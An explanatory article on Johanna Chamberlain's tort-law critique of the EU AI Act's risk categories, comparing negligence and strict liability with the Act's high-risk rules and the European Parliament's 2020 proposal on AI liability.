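# Johanna Chamberlain's tort-law critique of the EU AI Act's risk-based approach

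## Who is Johanna Chamberlain, and what did the article set out to do?

Johanna Chamberlain is a Swedish legal scholar at Uppsala University who works on tort law, the law that decides when someone who causes harm outside a contract must compensate the victim. In December 2022 she published *The Risk-Based Approach of the European Union’s Proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, an article on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act was then still a proposal, which sorted AI systems into risk categories and attached duties to each category in advance. Courts also judge risk when they decide tort claims, but one case at a time and after the damage has happened. Chamberlain (2022) compared these two ways of judging risk and asked what liability rules should go with the new categories.

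### Career

Chamberlain came to AI from privacy law. In her doctoral thesis, *Integritet och skadestånd* ("Privacy and tort law", 2020), she examined how claims for damages can protect personal data and private life in Sweden. She then took a postdoctoral post in commercial law at Uppsala's Department of Business Studies, in a project on AI in the financial sector. Uppsala University's *AI and the Financial Markets* describes the project's two concerns as harm to individuals and the possibility that AI could make the financial markets as a whole less stable. Chamberlain worked on the emerging EU rules on risk management and liability for AI systems, according to Uppsala University's *Lectures with new associate professors at the Faculty of Law*. The 2022 article came out of this project, though it contains almost nothing about finance.

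The university has since admitted her as a *docent*, or associate professor, which in Sweden is a title rather than a job. It corresponds to roughly four years of full-time research after the doctorate, and most holders work as senior lecturers. In 2024 she won the Stig Strömholm Prize, which Uppsala gives to an early-career scholar in the Nordic region for promoting "law as a cultural expression". The committee cited her thesis and the research that followed. In an interview for Uppsala University's *Johanna Chamberlain receives 2024 Stig Strömholm Prize* (2024), she said that law always develops in a social and cultural context, and that risk interests her partly because so many academic fields study it.

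In September 2024 Chamberlain returned to the Department of Law for a two-year project on damages for pollution with PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals found in firefighting foam and many other products. In a book published in December 2025, she deals with old emissions that have several possible culprits and evidence that lawyers find hard to assess. She suggests that Sweden may have to adjust its standard of proof for causation in pollution cases, which is stricter than in the neighbouring Nordic countries. Victims of AI systems can face a similar problem of proof, so the subject is related to her work on AI. Uppsala University's *PFAS contamination does not have to be time-barred* (2026), a press release about the book, lists her as docent and senior lecturer in private law at the Department of Law.

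### What tort law does

Tort law deals mostly with harm between people who have no contract with each other, such as a driver and the cyclist the driver hits. If the cyclist's claim succeeds, the driver (or more often an insurer) pays compensation, which can cover medical costs, lost income and a wrecked bicycle. It can sometimes also cover immaterial harm, which is harm other than financial loss, such as distress, loss of privacy or insult to dignity. Legal systems, including Sweden's, tend to be more cautious about compensating immaterial harm.

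The ordinary ground for liability is negligence, also called fault-based liability. The person who caused the harm pays only if they took less care than the law requires. In one of Chamberlain's examples, a person saws a branch off a tree in the garden and it falls on someone else's bike. To decide whether that person is liable, a court has to weigh the danger against what they could have known and done differently. The victim normally has to prove the carelessness. Legislators can reverse that burden with a presumption of fault, so the court treats the defendant as careless unless the defendant proves otherwise.

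Under strict liability, a defendant is liable even if they took care. According to the European Parliament's 2020 resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, which plays a large part in Chamberlain's article, many national laws impose strict liability for cars, hazardous activities and animals. Chamberlain adds military shooting exercises. She also points out that Swedish dog owners are strictly liable while cat owners are not. Dogs can do more damage, and owners can train and control them, which is doubtful with cats. Strict liability therefore falls on people who create a serious danger and have some power over it. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone did wrong, but must still show that the dog or the dangerous activity caused the injury.

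Legislators have a reason to use strict liability sparingly. Many dangerous activities are also necessary, and companies may stop carrying them out if liability becomes too heavy. Chamberlain sees the choice between fault-based and strict liability as itself a judgement about risk, which the legislator makes for a whole activity.

A victim's decision to accept a risk can also limit or remove the right to compensation. A person who joins a football match, for example, accepts a certain amount of rough play. Swedish law limits this assumption of risk. A person can consent to assault of the lower degree but not of the standard degree, and Chamberlain cites a 2018 judgment on this about violence in an ice hockey game.

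All of this law applies once somebody has suffered harm. Regulation starts earlier, because it tells companies what they must do before a product reaches the market, and an authority can punish a breach even if nobody gets hurt. But the prospect of paying damages also affects behaviour beforehand. The European Parliament describes liability as having a "double role", compensating victims and giving people an economic reason to avoid causing harm.

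### The four risk levels of the 2021 proposal

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU body that drafts legislation, presented its proposal for the AI Act. Its press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), called the proposal the "first-ever legal framework on AI". The proposal took a risk-based approach, in which the duties attached to a system depend on its risk category. It set out four risk levels, often drawn as a pyramid with a few systems at the top and most at the bottom.

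The proposal banned the sale and use of systems in the top category, unacceptable risk. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the proposal, gives the example of governments using AI for "social scoring", or rating people. The ban also covered systems that manipulate people without their awareness or exploit vulnerable groups such as children in ways likely to harm them. With limited exceptions, it also barred police from using live biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places.

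Chamberlain compares banned AI systems with electricity, railways and dynamite blasting, which are lawful but commonly subject to strict liability. A legislator who bans an AI system outright must therefore consider it more dangerous than any of these activities. Dynamite threatens life and property, whereas most of the banned AI practices threaten things like dignity and privacy, which are harder to define and measure.

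Most of the proposal, from Article 6 to Article 51, dealt with high-risk systems. The AI Act permits these only if they meet listed safety and oversight requirements. Software that scores exams is an example, because a score can decide a person's access to education or a profession. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside check before sale, such as a machine, a toy or a medical device. Stand-alone systems were also high-risk if they were used in a field listed in an annex, such as employment, public services, border control or law enforcement. Before a high-risk system went on the market, it had to pass a conformity assessment, which checked it against the Act's requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Supervision continued after sale, and providers, the companies that develop or market the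 systems, had to report serious incidents.

Limited-risk systems carried a duty to inform. According to SCL's *European Commission proposes a risk-based approach to regulate use of AI*, people talking to a chatbot had to know they were talking to a machine, so that they could decide whether to continue. Similar duties applied to deepfakes and emotion-detection systems. The great majority of AI systems, including spam filters and video games, fell under minimal risk. The proposal put no obligations on these and only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

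Chamberlain makes a small mistake in describing the lower risk levels. She lists chatbots and customer service systems as minimal risk, while SCL and eucrim's *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* correctly put chatbots under limited risk. Chamberlain herself notes that the duty to inform applies to systems that interact with humans. The mistake does not affect her main argument, which concerns high-risk systems far more than chatbots.

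The four levels remained in the final law. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, sums up the principle in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules".

### The missing liability rules

The 2021 proposal provided for large fines against companies but contained no rules on liability. If a high-risk system scored a student's exam wrongly and the student lost a university place, the student would have had to seek damages under other law. In Sweden, that includes ordinary tort law, which is technology-neutral and so applies to AI systems, as Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, notes. Such a claim might still fail, particularly if the student's loss is hard to put into money.

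The EU institutions took up liability in separate texts, and the article moves between several of them. In order of date, the main instruments are:

- **20 October 2020:** the Parliament's 2020 resolution, which called for a regulation on civil liability claims against operators, meaning those who control the risk of an AI system. The European Parliament adopted it by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It was a request to the Commission and had no force as law.
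- **21 April 2021:** the Commission's proposal for the AI Act.
- **28 September 2022:** the Commission's proposal for an *AI Liability Directive* (2022), meant to ease proof in fault-based claims over AI harm. The Commission has since withdrawn it.
- **September 2022:** the Commission's proposal for a revised Product Liability Directive, which extended manufacturers' strict liability for defective products to software and AI.
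- **2024:** the AI Act as adopted, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

Chamberlain wrote before the last of these existed. The article went online on 5 December 2022, about ten weeks after the AI Liability Directive proposal, and appeared in print in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* in March 2023. She discusses the two directive proposals only briefly and spends much more time on the Parliament's 2020 resolution, because the resolution ties liability to levels of risk, whereas the directive proposals are not mainly based on risk categories.

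### Question, method and aim

In the article, Chamberlain asks how tort law can contribute to a better understanding of the AI Act's risk-based approach and of the liability rules developing around it. She starts by observing that risk is "not a legal concept", although the proposed Act rests on it. She had also been working on the idea in a chapter with Andreas Kotsios and in an article on the history of risk and trust in EU law that lawpub.se's *Articles by Johanna Chamberlain* dates to November 2022.

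Chamberlain looks to tort law for help, but first considers insurance law, where risk is central. An insurance contract names particular risks as precisely as it can. It may, for example, cover burglary only if the thief had to force entry. Statisticians then calculate the price. Insurance law therefore offers little general legal reasoning that could be applied to a new technology. Tort law offers more, because courts have to assess dangers that nobody wrote down beforehand. Swedish tort law is a reasonable place to find such reasoning because risk is a prominent feature of that field in particular, as Carlsson and Friberg (2018) observe in *Risk in Swedish Tort Law*.

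Chamberlain compares legal texts and principles. She first identifies where tort law deals with risk, which is in the negligence assessment, strict liability and assumption of risk. Most of her examples are Swedish, with some Finnish cases and some wider European and American scholarship. She then compares the four risk levels of the proposed AI Act with these tort law principles, and turns to the Parliament's resolution to see what liability might look like if it followed the same levels. She also draws comparisons with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already gives people a right to damages.

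This kind of comparison can show where two ways of thinking about risk agree and conflict, but not how often AI systems cause harm or how victims fare in court. The article analyses no court case about AI. It also starts from a Swedish perspective, and Chamberlain notes that attitudes to strict liability differ significantly across the EU, so what seems a natural extension of the law in Sweden may look quite different in another member state.

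Chamberlain considered it "unrealistic to provide solutions" while the AI Act was unfinished and the liability rules were still proposals. The article's stated purpose was to better understand the difficulties of regulating AI and risk. She did recommend that legislators draw on existing tort law, above all the negligence assessment and strict liability, with the case law and theory behind them. She treated assumption of risk as peripheral for the time being, but likely to become more important once AI rules and practices were established.

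## Can the risk of an AI system be fixed in advance?

Chamberlain doubts that a risk category fixed in advance can be fair to every AI system in it, though in the end she accepts the categories.

### The negligence test

Chamberlain describes the test in two parts. The court first works through four questions:

1. How likely was damage?
2. How extensive could the damage have been?
3. What else could the person have done?
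4. Could the person have realised all of this at the time?

It then weighs the likelihood and extent of the damage against the available alternatives and what the person knew or could have foreseen. Someone who ignores a small chance of serious damage can be negligent if they knew about it and could easily have avoided it. If they had no practical alternative, or nobody in their position could have foreseen the danger, they may not be liable.

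How risky an activity is depends on the circumstances. Kicking a ball in a park, one of Chamberlain's examples, is nearly harmless on an empty lawn but more dangerous beside a crowded café. She also cites two Finnish judgments, one about a fire involving minors and the other about a collision between a hunting dog and a car. A court could not decide cases like these by assigning ball games or hunting dogs to a risk category.

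### The objections to fixed categories

Chamberlain's main objection is that if risk varies with every circumstance, a category fixed beforehand will be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others.

She adds that risk is subjective, so legislators have to harmonise many different perceptions. This is a weaker reason to prefer tort law, because courts have the same difficulty. They measure a defendant's conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, even if the victim was unusually fearful or calm.

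Chamberlain also worries about the AI Act's list of banned practices, because a harmful practice that nobody thought to list can go ahead. The GDPR instead sets the conditions under which a company may process personal data, and any processing outside those conditions is unlawful. She notes that EU consumer law already uses blacklists like the AI Act's.

Events have since supported her criticism. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added to the Act's list of banned practices AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. "Nudification" apps had spread since the Act's adoption, and the original list did not expressly cover them. Other laws, including criminal law, could already apply to this conduct, but the AI Act had a gap for more than two years. The Act entered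 into force on 1 August 2024, and the new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

The new bans also contain something close to a negligence test. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system intended to make such images, or if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. An authority will have to ask what the provider could have foreseen and what else it could have done, which are two of the four questions in the negligence test.

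Chamberlain worries about the unsupervised systems at the bottom of the pyramid. She asks who can guarantee that companies will never use data from video games or spam filters to profile people. Ebers gives health care examples, such as robots that talk to elderly people every day and apps that advise on exercise and nutrition. If such a product does not count as a medical device, it can fall outside the high-risk category and still affect a person's body or mental health.

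### Chamberlain's reply

Chamberlain answers most of her own objections. Nobody can describe every risk that an AI system might pose, even in an insurance contract, so "standardisation is necessary". She considers an alternative, a general rule that anyone who causes harm by using AI without sufficient care must pay. Under that rule, each company would interpret "sufficient care" for itself and could experiment with harmful systems, and a court would step in only after damage of unknown extent. She finds that acceptable for accidents such as a smashed vase, but with AI the legislator knows one thing in advance, that an AI system is involved, and can act on it.

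She also argues that the categories do not exclude the kind of weighing that courts do, because the legislator has compared the typical benefits and risks of the systems in each category. The risks of banned practices outweigh the benefits. High-risk systems are useful enough to allow under controls, and for limited-risk systems, informing the user is enough. Because new risks will emerge, she wants legislators to monitor and adjust the categories continually.

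Ebers disputes that this weighing took place. In his view, a "truly" risk-based law would rest on evidence and weigh a system's dangers against its benefits, including what is lost by not using it. He finds that the AI Act deals almost entirely with preventing harm. The Commission admitted in its impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. Parliament and the member states then added more bans and high-risk uses with little justification. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary". CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported his research, though he describes the research as independent.

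Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act more as Chamberlain does. They point to exceptions such as the one for emotion recognition, which the Act bans at work but allows for medical or safety reasons. This exception makes sense only if the legislator considered the system's purpose. Ebers himself notes that the Commission must consider benefits when it adds a use to the high-risk list, although he wants benefits to be a separate criterion rather than one factor among many. The Act therefore involves some weighing of risks against benefits, but the evidence behind it is thin. Chamberlain's account of a legislator balancing the two reconstructs the Act's logic more than it describes how the list was drawn up.

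Even a careful weighing would only partly answer her main objection, because it would concern typical systems and give no individual assessment to a person with an untypical system or injury. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that legislators should have written a general test for high risk instead of a list. Such a test would be closer to tort law, but unless it were very clear, it would give companies less certainty about their obligations. Chamberlain stresses that businesses need to know early whether the law will regulate their systems heavily or not at all.

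### A CV-screening tool in two firms

Suppose two employers buy the same tool, which scores job applicants from their CVs. A small firm receives 50 applications a year, and the owner reads every one before looking at the scores. A large firm receives 20,000 and lets the tool reject the lowest-scoring applicants automatically.

Under the negligence test, a court would have more reason to find the large firm careless than the small one. The owner of the small firm will probably notice when the tool gives a good candidate a low score. In the large firm nobody will, so a mistake is more likely to keep someone from getting a job. The large firm also has better alternatives, since it could have staff check a sample of the rejections at little cost per applicant. With thousands of results to study, it can also more easily discover that the tool marks down, say, people with career breaks.

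The 2021 proposal made no such distinction. Recruitment was on the list of high-risk uses, so the tool was high-risk in both firms.

Article 6(3) of the adopted Act seems to make individual circumstances relevant again. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, and tools that improve or check work a human has already done. Ebers gives the example of software that finds duplicates in a dataset. The small firm's owner might hope to qualify because they read the CVs first.

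But ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example their likely performance at work, so a tool that scores applicants profiles them. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that recruitment tools may be high-risk if they materially influence the decision, even when a human makes it.

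| Test | Small firm, owner reads every CV | Large firm, automatic rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably careful enough | More likely careless |
| 2021 proposal | High-risk | High-risk |
| Adopted Act, Article 6(3) | High-risk, because the tool profiles applicants | High-risk, for the same reason |

The Act is less crude than the table suggests, because circumstances still matter after a system has been classified. Human oversight, for example, must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider that expects customers to use its tool to reject people automatically therefore needs stronger safeguards than one whose tool only supports a human reader. This supports Chamberlain's view that fixed categories leave room for individual factors, although the small firm's tool still has to go through the whole high-risk procedure.

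### Measuring the risk, and who measures it

The adopted Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. These are also the first two elements of the negligence test, but Gasiola and colleagues show that each can be measured in several ways.

The probability of harm depends on whether one measures it per application or per year. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects a suitable person in 1 of every 100 applications, and the small firm's owner catches nine out of ten of these mistakes. The chance of harm per application is then 1% in the large firm and 0.1% in the small one. Over a year, the large firm can expect about 200 wrongful rejections, while the small firm has roughly a 5% chance of even one. A provider that wants its product to look safe will prefer the figure per application, which looks low for both firms.

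Severity is even harder to measure, because many of the rights that the Act protects have no natural unit. Courts do sometimes put a monetary value on violations of these rights. In *Bindl v Commission*, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country. For rights such as free expression, Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by seriousness without giving them a value in euros.

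The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each harm and add up the results, which gives the *expected risk*. But a catastrophic and very unlikely harm can then get the same score as a common nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor looks at severity and considers probability only afterwards. This fits the Act's list of bans. The legislator prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions, and didn't ask how often it goes wrong.

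Ebers doubts that such scales suit fundamental rights at all. He argues that an action either violates a right or does not, and that risk analysis measures risk across society as a whole, so a severe injury to one person can be averaged out. Tort law avoids the second problem because a court deals with one claimant at a time.

Gasiola and colleagues call choosing the convenient method of assessing risk "risk hacking". For instance, a provider could collect very little data about how its system performs, find no recorded harm, and estimate the probability of harm at zero. The danger is greatest where providers classify their own systems, as they do under Article 6(3).

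Chamberlain asks who is to conduct the risk assessment, since an operator or provider may judge its own system leniently. She answers that notified bodies, independent organisations that check products before sale, are supposed to prevent this. She relied too much on them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) point out in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* that self-certification was the default in the 2021 proposal. Among the stand-alone systems, only biometric identification could require a notified body. The maker of a CV-screening tool was to check its own compliance and attach the CE mark itself, whereas Chamberlain describes the mark as a sign of approval by a public authority.

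Chamberlain's question has therefore become more important than her answer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider decides whether a system is high-risk, and market surveillance authorities supervise that decision. The draft closes some loopholes. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a provider that relies on Article 6(3) must also document its reasoning, explain why the system does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database.

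Providers can also misclassify a system in good faith. For *Assessing high risk AI* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts. It found that many who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess its risks to fundamental rights systematically.

### Notices and assumption of risk

For limited-risk systems, the legislator relies on telling people that they are dealing with AI. Chamberlain suggests that this could raise the question of assumption of risk. If a user reads the notice and keeps using the system, a company might argue that the user accepted the risk.

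Chamberlain doubts that the consent argument would be sound, because people have to know what they are consenting to. Many people do not understand what a deepfake is, or why it matters that they are talking to a machine. Chatbots are the obvious example because Article 52 of the 2021 proposal covered them, although she lists them as minimal-risk.

The comparison with football supports her doubt. Players know from experience what a hard tackle is, and courts ask whether the injury went beyond what they had accepted. Someone who reads "you are chatting with an AI" isn't told that it may invent a legal deadline or recommend a dangerous dose of medicine, so they have accepted little more than a conversation with a machine. Some people also have no real choice, such as a customer whose bank offers no other way to get help.

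EU legislators require more than a notice when they want real consent. Under the 2026 ban on intimate images, a provider may offer a system that depicts a real person only if that person's consent is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A line of text above a chat window falls far short of that standard. The duty to inform has generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, so courts may soon have to decide what legal effect such notices have.

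Chamberlain also asks whether anyone will be able to assume the risk of AI, given the Act's bans and restrictions. For some banned systems this is probably impossible, since a person cannot knowingly accept manipulation that works only if they are unaware of it.

### Risk and uncertainty

Chamberlain's case for standardisation rests on the claim that the risks of AI are "largely unknown today". Ebers, following the economist Frank Knight, uses "risk" for dangers whose probability and effects people can quantify, so strictly speaking, largely unknown dangers are not risks. Under *uncertainty*, people know that they lack this information. There are also dangers that nobody has thought of yet. An insurer can calculate the risk of burglary from past claims, but nobody has comparable records for a new kind of AI system.

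Chamberlain and Kotsios make this distinction central to their criticism of the EU's approach in *Defining Risk and Promoting Trust in AI Systems*. They find both "risk" and "trust" problematic as legal concepts and examine the problems of basing regulation on them. The usual account relies on both concepts, holding that once the law has brought the risks under control, people will trust AI and AI services will move freely within the EU.

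The distinction also reveals a difficulty in the 2022 article. If nobody knows the risks of AI, the legislator cannot have weighed them accurately against the benefits of each category. Legislators may still have good reason to act early as a precaution. A "high-risk" label would then mean that a mistake in this field could be serious, but would give little information about how often mistakes happen. This is also the most natural way to read a list organised by fields such as education, employment and policing.

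### Reasonableness inside the high-risk category

The negligence test can also apply later under the Act, when a provider of a high-risk system has to decide how much safety is enough. The Commission's 2021 text required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this unworkable, because a provider can always add one more precaution.

They support this with the history of medical devices, where the Commission insisted on the same standard without regard to cost. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop. Some consultants advised their clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document.

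Fraser and Bello y Villarino instead propose the reasonableness standard that courts use in negligence cases. Under the common-law version, courts consider the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions, and how those precautions would affect the usefulness of the activity. Chamberlain's Swedish version does not list usefulness separately. Usefulness matters in setting speed limits, for example, because a limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless.

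The main objection to the proposal is that a software company would have to weigh one person's safety against another's convenience before anyone had used the system. Judges have the authority to do this and still find it hard, and a company saves money if it settles doubts in its own favour. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this objection seriously, so they want guidance from regulators, a say for the people affected, and a rule that doubts count in favour of safety. One such rule, "as low as reasonably practicable", excuses a company only from precautions whose burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

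The final text adopted only some of Parliament's wording. Providers must reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", as Parliament proposed, but the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" rather than "reasonably judged" to be so. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* nevertheless interprets the Act in line with the "reasonably practicable" standard. If courts and regulators agree, providers will have to apply much of the negligence test themselves before they sell a high-risk system. This would put Chamberlain's advice to draw on tort law into practice, but only for systems already listed as high-risk.

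### The high-risk rules in late 2026

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as the CV-screening tool, and a year later for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The July 2026 regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national bodies needed to run the system were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the first duties were due to start.

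The list of high-risk uses can still change, because the Commission must review it every year and can add, amend or remove uses under set conditions. Parliament had asked for a review every six months in its 2020 resolution. The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one. The Commission published draft classification guidelines in May 2026, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

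## Should high-risk AI carry strict liability, and for which harms?

If an AI system harms someone even though its operator took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the victim to bear the loss, while strict liability would make the operator pay. Chamberlain finds many similarities between the traditional arguments for strict liability and the EU's treatment of high-risk AI, but she is wary of applying strict liability to all high-risk systems.

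### The traditional arguments

Legislators usually impose strict liability on activities that society needs but that remain dangerous even when people are careful, such as running trains. The railway company knows more about the danger than its passengers do and can do more to reduce it. If it must pay for every accident, it has a reason to take great care. It can also spread the cost among all its customers, while an injured passenger would have to bear it alone. Courts also don't have to find out which careless act, if any, caused the accident. Legislators have to weigh these advantages against the possible loss of necessary suppliers.

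The Swedish distinction between dogs and cats depends on how much damage the animal can do and how far its owner can control it. High-risk AI can clearly do serious damage, but control is harder to judge. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool decides which jobs to use it for and how much human checking to add, but usually cannot see why one applicant scored lower than another.

In its 2020 resolution, the European Parliament explained liability for animals the other way round, as liability for a risk the owner cannot control. The two explanations are compatible. A dog owner cannot predict every bite but can keep the dog on a lead. Similarly, the operator of an AI system cannot predict every output but can limit what the system does.

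The Swedish rule on dogs also applies to a fixed category, so it treats the owner of an elderly dachshund the same as the owner of a guard dog. Risk is therefore sometimes classified by category in tort law too, the approach Chamberlain questions in the AI Act.

### Why a blanket rule would be "quite radical"

The AI Act treats high-risk systems as useful but dangerous, much as legislators have long treated railways and electricity. Chamberlain still calls Parliament's plan for strict liability "quite radical", because it means deciding in advance that every high-risk AI system resembles a dangerous activity. Earlier strict liability rules covered specific activities, such as blasting with dynamite, whereas the AI Act's high-risk category includes exam scoring, border control and the safety components of machines.

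She adds that the risks of AI are less well known than those of the older activities and could have a larger impact. This uncertainty can also count in favour of strict liability, because somebody has to bear the unknown risks and the operator at least chose to use the system.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove wrongdoing or, as Chamberlain writes, "the causal link between wrongdoing and the loss suffered", but they would still have to prove that the activity caused the damage. Parliament's draft rules would have made operators liable only for harm "caused by" an activity, device or process driven by their system, and included no presumption to help victims prove causation.

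If a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, it is obvious that the robot caused the injury. Causation is much harder to prove for a patient who got worse after an AI system gave their case a low priority. Under strict liability, the patient would not need to find the error in the software, but would still have to show that the low priority made them worse, rather than the illness itself or a doctor's separate mistake.

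### Parliament's 2020 resolution

Parliament's resolution came with a complete draft regulation that defined an AI system as high-risk if its autonomous operation had a significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Whether the potential was significant depended on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the system's degree of autonomy, and how and where people used it. Chamberlain finds this definition helpful because it builds on the same elements as the negligence test, so tort cases could supply arguments and examples for classifying AI systems.

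But this definition is narrower than the AI Act's. Parliament adopted the resolution six months before the Commission proposed the Act, and the resolution was mainly concerned with systems that put many strangers at risk in public places. The draft contrasts people in a public square, whom nobody can identify beforehand, with hospital patients who have agreed to surgery. The resolution also describes the technology as "still very rare".

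The draft regulation was to have its own list of high-risk systems, but Parliament left it blank, so there is no way to know whether a CV-screening tool would have been on it. Chamberlain describes the list as an annex to "the AI regulation", which blurs the difference between its high-risk category and the AI Act's. Parliament mentioned biased recruitment decisions as one of the severe harms that AI can cause, but a job applicant, unlike a passer-by, is not exposed to the system at random. Strict liability is a much less radical idea for a short list of autonomous machines than for everything the AI Act classifies as high-risk.

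The operator of a listed system would have been liable even if it had taken every precaution and the system had acted autonomously, unless force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, caused the harm or the victim alone was to blame. There were two kinds of operator. A bus company that runs driverless shuttles would be a *frontend operator*, because it has some control over the risk and benefits from the service. A firm that continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support would be a *backend operator*, unless product liability law already covered it. The victim could claim the full amount from either, and the two would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. This partly answers the doubt about control, since the bus company would not bear the whole cost of decisions made by the firm behind the software.

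Parliament also capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or immaterial harm. Each cap covered all the victims of one operation of the system together. If a shuttle injured ten people who had each lost €500,000, they would share €2 million, or €200,000 each. The draft preserved other claims, for example under contract, product liability and anti-discrimination law, but did not mention ordinary negligence, so it is unclear whether the passengers could have sued a careless operator for the rest.

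The draft would have voided any agreement that limited the victim's rights under it, so a company could hardly have argued that a user gave up those rights by clicking past a notice.

### Would minimal-risk systems stay under ordinary negligence?

For all other AI systems, Parliament proposed fault-based liability with a presumption of fault. To avoid liability, an operator would usually have had to prove that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. Chamberlain reads this rule as covering limited-risk systems and concludes that minimal-risk systems would stay under ordinary negligence.

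The resolution contradicts Chamberlain. Paragraph 20 covers "all activities, devices or processes driven by AI-systems" that cause harm and are not on the list, and Article 8 of the draft makes no exception for minimal risk. Parliament acknowledged that the vast majority of AI systems perform trivial tasks with little or no risk, but it included them anyway. Its scheme had two main levels, and she seems to have read the AI Act's four levels into it.

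Suppose a family's robot vacuum cleaner breaks a visitor's laptop. On Chamberlain's reading of the resolution, the visitor would have to show that the family had been careless. Under the resolution itself, the family would have to prove that they used and maintained the machine properly, although it expected less of consumers than of professionals. The resolution therefore matched liability to risk less closely than she thought, but it supports her broader remark that the EU institutions treat AI systems as risky by nature.

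Parliament also wanted strict liability for systems outside the list that the Commission had not yet assessed, if they caused repeated incidents with serious harm. The Commission would then have had to consider adding the system to the list, with effect from the first such incident. This would have reduced the danger of gaps that Chamberlain sees in fixed lists.

### Insurance

Strict liability does little for a victim if the operator cannot pay. Parliament therefore wanted to require operators of listed systems to carry liability insurance, as motorists must. It also wanted the Commission to start the risk assessment at the same time as the product safety assessment, so that no high-risk system would be in use without insurance.

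Chamberlain supports compulsory insurance because businesses can insure against liability more easily than individuals can deal with the risk themselves, and customers share the cost through slightly higher prices. She asks how insurers can cover something "widely unknown", but is not very worried, because insurers have always dealt with imagined events and many existing policies probably cover AI already.

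This is too optimistic about the price of insurance. Insurers normally calculate premiums from past claims, and Parliament acknowledged that such data did not exist for AI. It feared that insurers left to themselves would offer one standard policy at a very high premium, and that operators would choose the cheapest cover instead of the best. Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU compensation fund and asked the Commission to work with insurers on better data and models. The caps would have helped, because insurers would at least have known the maximum they could owe for one accident.

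Insurance can also weaken the preventive effect of strict liability. An operator has less reason to spend money on safety if it pays the same premium however safe its system is. Insurers can correct this by charging careful operators less, but they need data for that too.

### Immaterial harm in Swedish law

Many high-risk AI systems are more likely to cause humiliation, discrimination or loss of privacy than injury or property damage. Chamberlain explains that under the main rule in Swedish law, victims can recover economic loss without a special provision but need a specific legal basis to recover for immaterial harm.

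Her example of such a basis is Chapter 2, Section 3 of the Swedish Tort Liability Act, which compensates people who are seriously violated through a crime against their person, liberty, peace or honour. The thesis *Kränkningsersättning* notes that the offender does not have to be convicted first, but there must still be a criminal act of one of these kinds. A company that uses a badly designed exam-scoring tool has normally committed no such crime, so the student would need another legal basis to claim compensation for the distress.

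Chamberlain examined this problem for privacy in her 2020 thesis, *Integritet och skadestånd*. Apart from European law, Sweden has no general rule protecting privacy. Legislators found the concept too vague and gave priority to freedom of expression, press freedom and public access to official documents. They created sanctions only for particular invasions of privacy, so protection was scattered across many areas of law.

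In the thesis, Chamberlain tries to avoid having to define privacy by using a model called *contextual integrity*, which tests whether information has moved in a way that fits the social norms of the situation. A job applicant, for example, expects an employer to read their CV but not to pass it to a lender that wants to estimate their future income. She uses the model to interpret Swedish damages cases and argues that tort law can protect privacy better if courts pay attention to such norms. The model could help a court recognise harm from an AI system that misuses personal data, but it is less useful to an applicant whose data went only where it should and who still received an unfair score.

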